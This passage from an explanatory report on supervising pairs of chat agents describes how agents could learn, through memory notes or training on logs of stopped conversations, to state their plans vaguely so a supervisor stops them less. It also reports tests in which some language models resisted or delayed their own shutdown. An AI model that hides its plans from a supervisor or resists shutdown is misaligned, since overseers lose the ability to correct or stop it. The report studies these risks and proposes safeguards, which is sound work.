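An earlier stop could still influence an agent that has a memory. Suppose the agent saves a note that the supervisor ended the last run after it asked to make a payment. On the next run, it might avoid asking, or ask in vaguer terms. If both agents can read the note, stopping one also affects the other.

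Later training on the logs could have a similar effect. Suppose the developer gives one point for each finished task and none for each stopped conversation. If the supervisor stops 20% of the conversations in which the agents state their plans plainly but only 5% of those in which they are vague, and the agents finish all the rest, plain agents average 0.80 points per conversation and vague agents average 0.95. Training would then favour vague agents even if their plans were no better. It might also favour a programmer that keeps the trader from writing anything alarming, much as Bob's car kept Adam from braking.

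This is a guess about chat agents. El Mhamdi and colleagues studied small tables of values, had in mind agents that don't communicate, and left neural networks to future work. Chat agents read each other's messages, which should help each tell why a reward has changed, but they may not see each other's tool calls. A developer who trains on logs of stopped conversations could have someone score what the agents did before the stop, instead of counting every stop as a failure or discarding the conversation.

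### Models that resisted shutdown

In tests during 2025 and 2026, some language models acted to prevent or delay their own shutdown. Researchers disagree about whether this shows self-preservation or only conflicting instructions, since a model told both to finish a task and to allow a shutdown can't always do both.

The two readings overlap, because Omohundro's argument never required a wish to survive. It predicts that an agent will avoid shutdown in order to finish its task. The readings differ in practice on whether clearer instructions would solve the problem. If a model stops resisting once the developer states that a shutdown order overrides the task, conflicting instructions are the better explanation. That explanation would be much harder to defend if the model kept resisting after such a statement, or after the task was done. Even then, the model might be playing the familiar character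 of an AI that fights for its life, as the role-play account suggests.

The supervisor of a pair of agents can add a line to both system prompts saying that a stop order takes priority over the task. Adding it requires almost no effort and may reduce the agents' resistance to being stopped, but it can't replace a kill switch outside the conversation.
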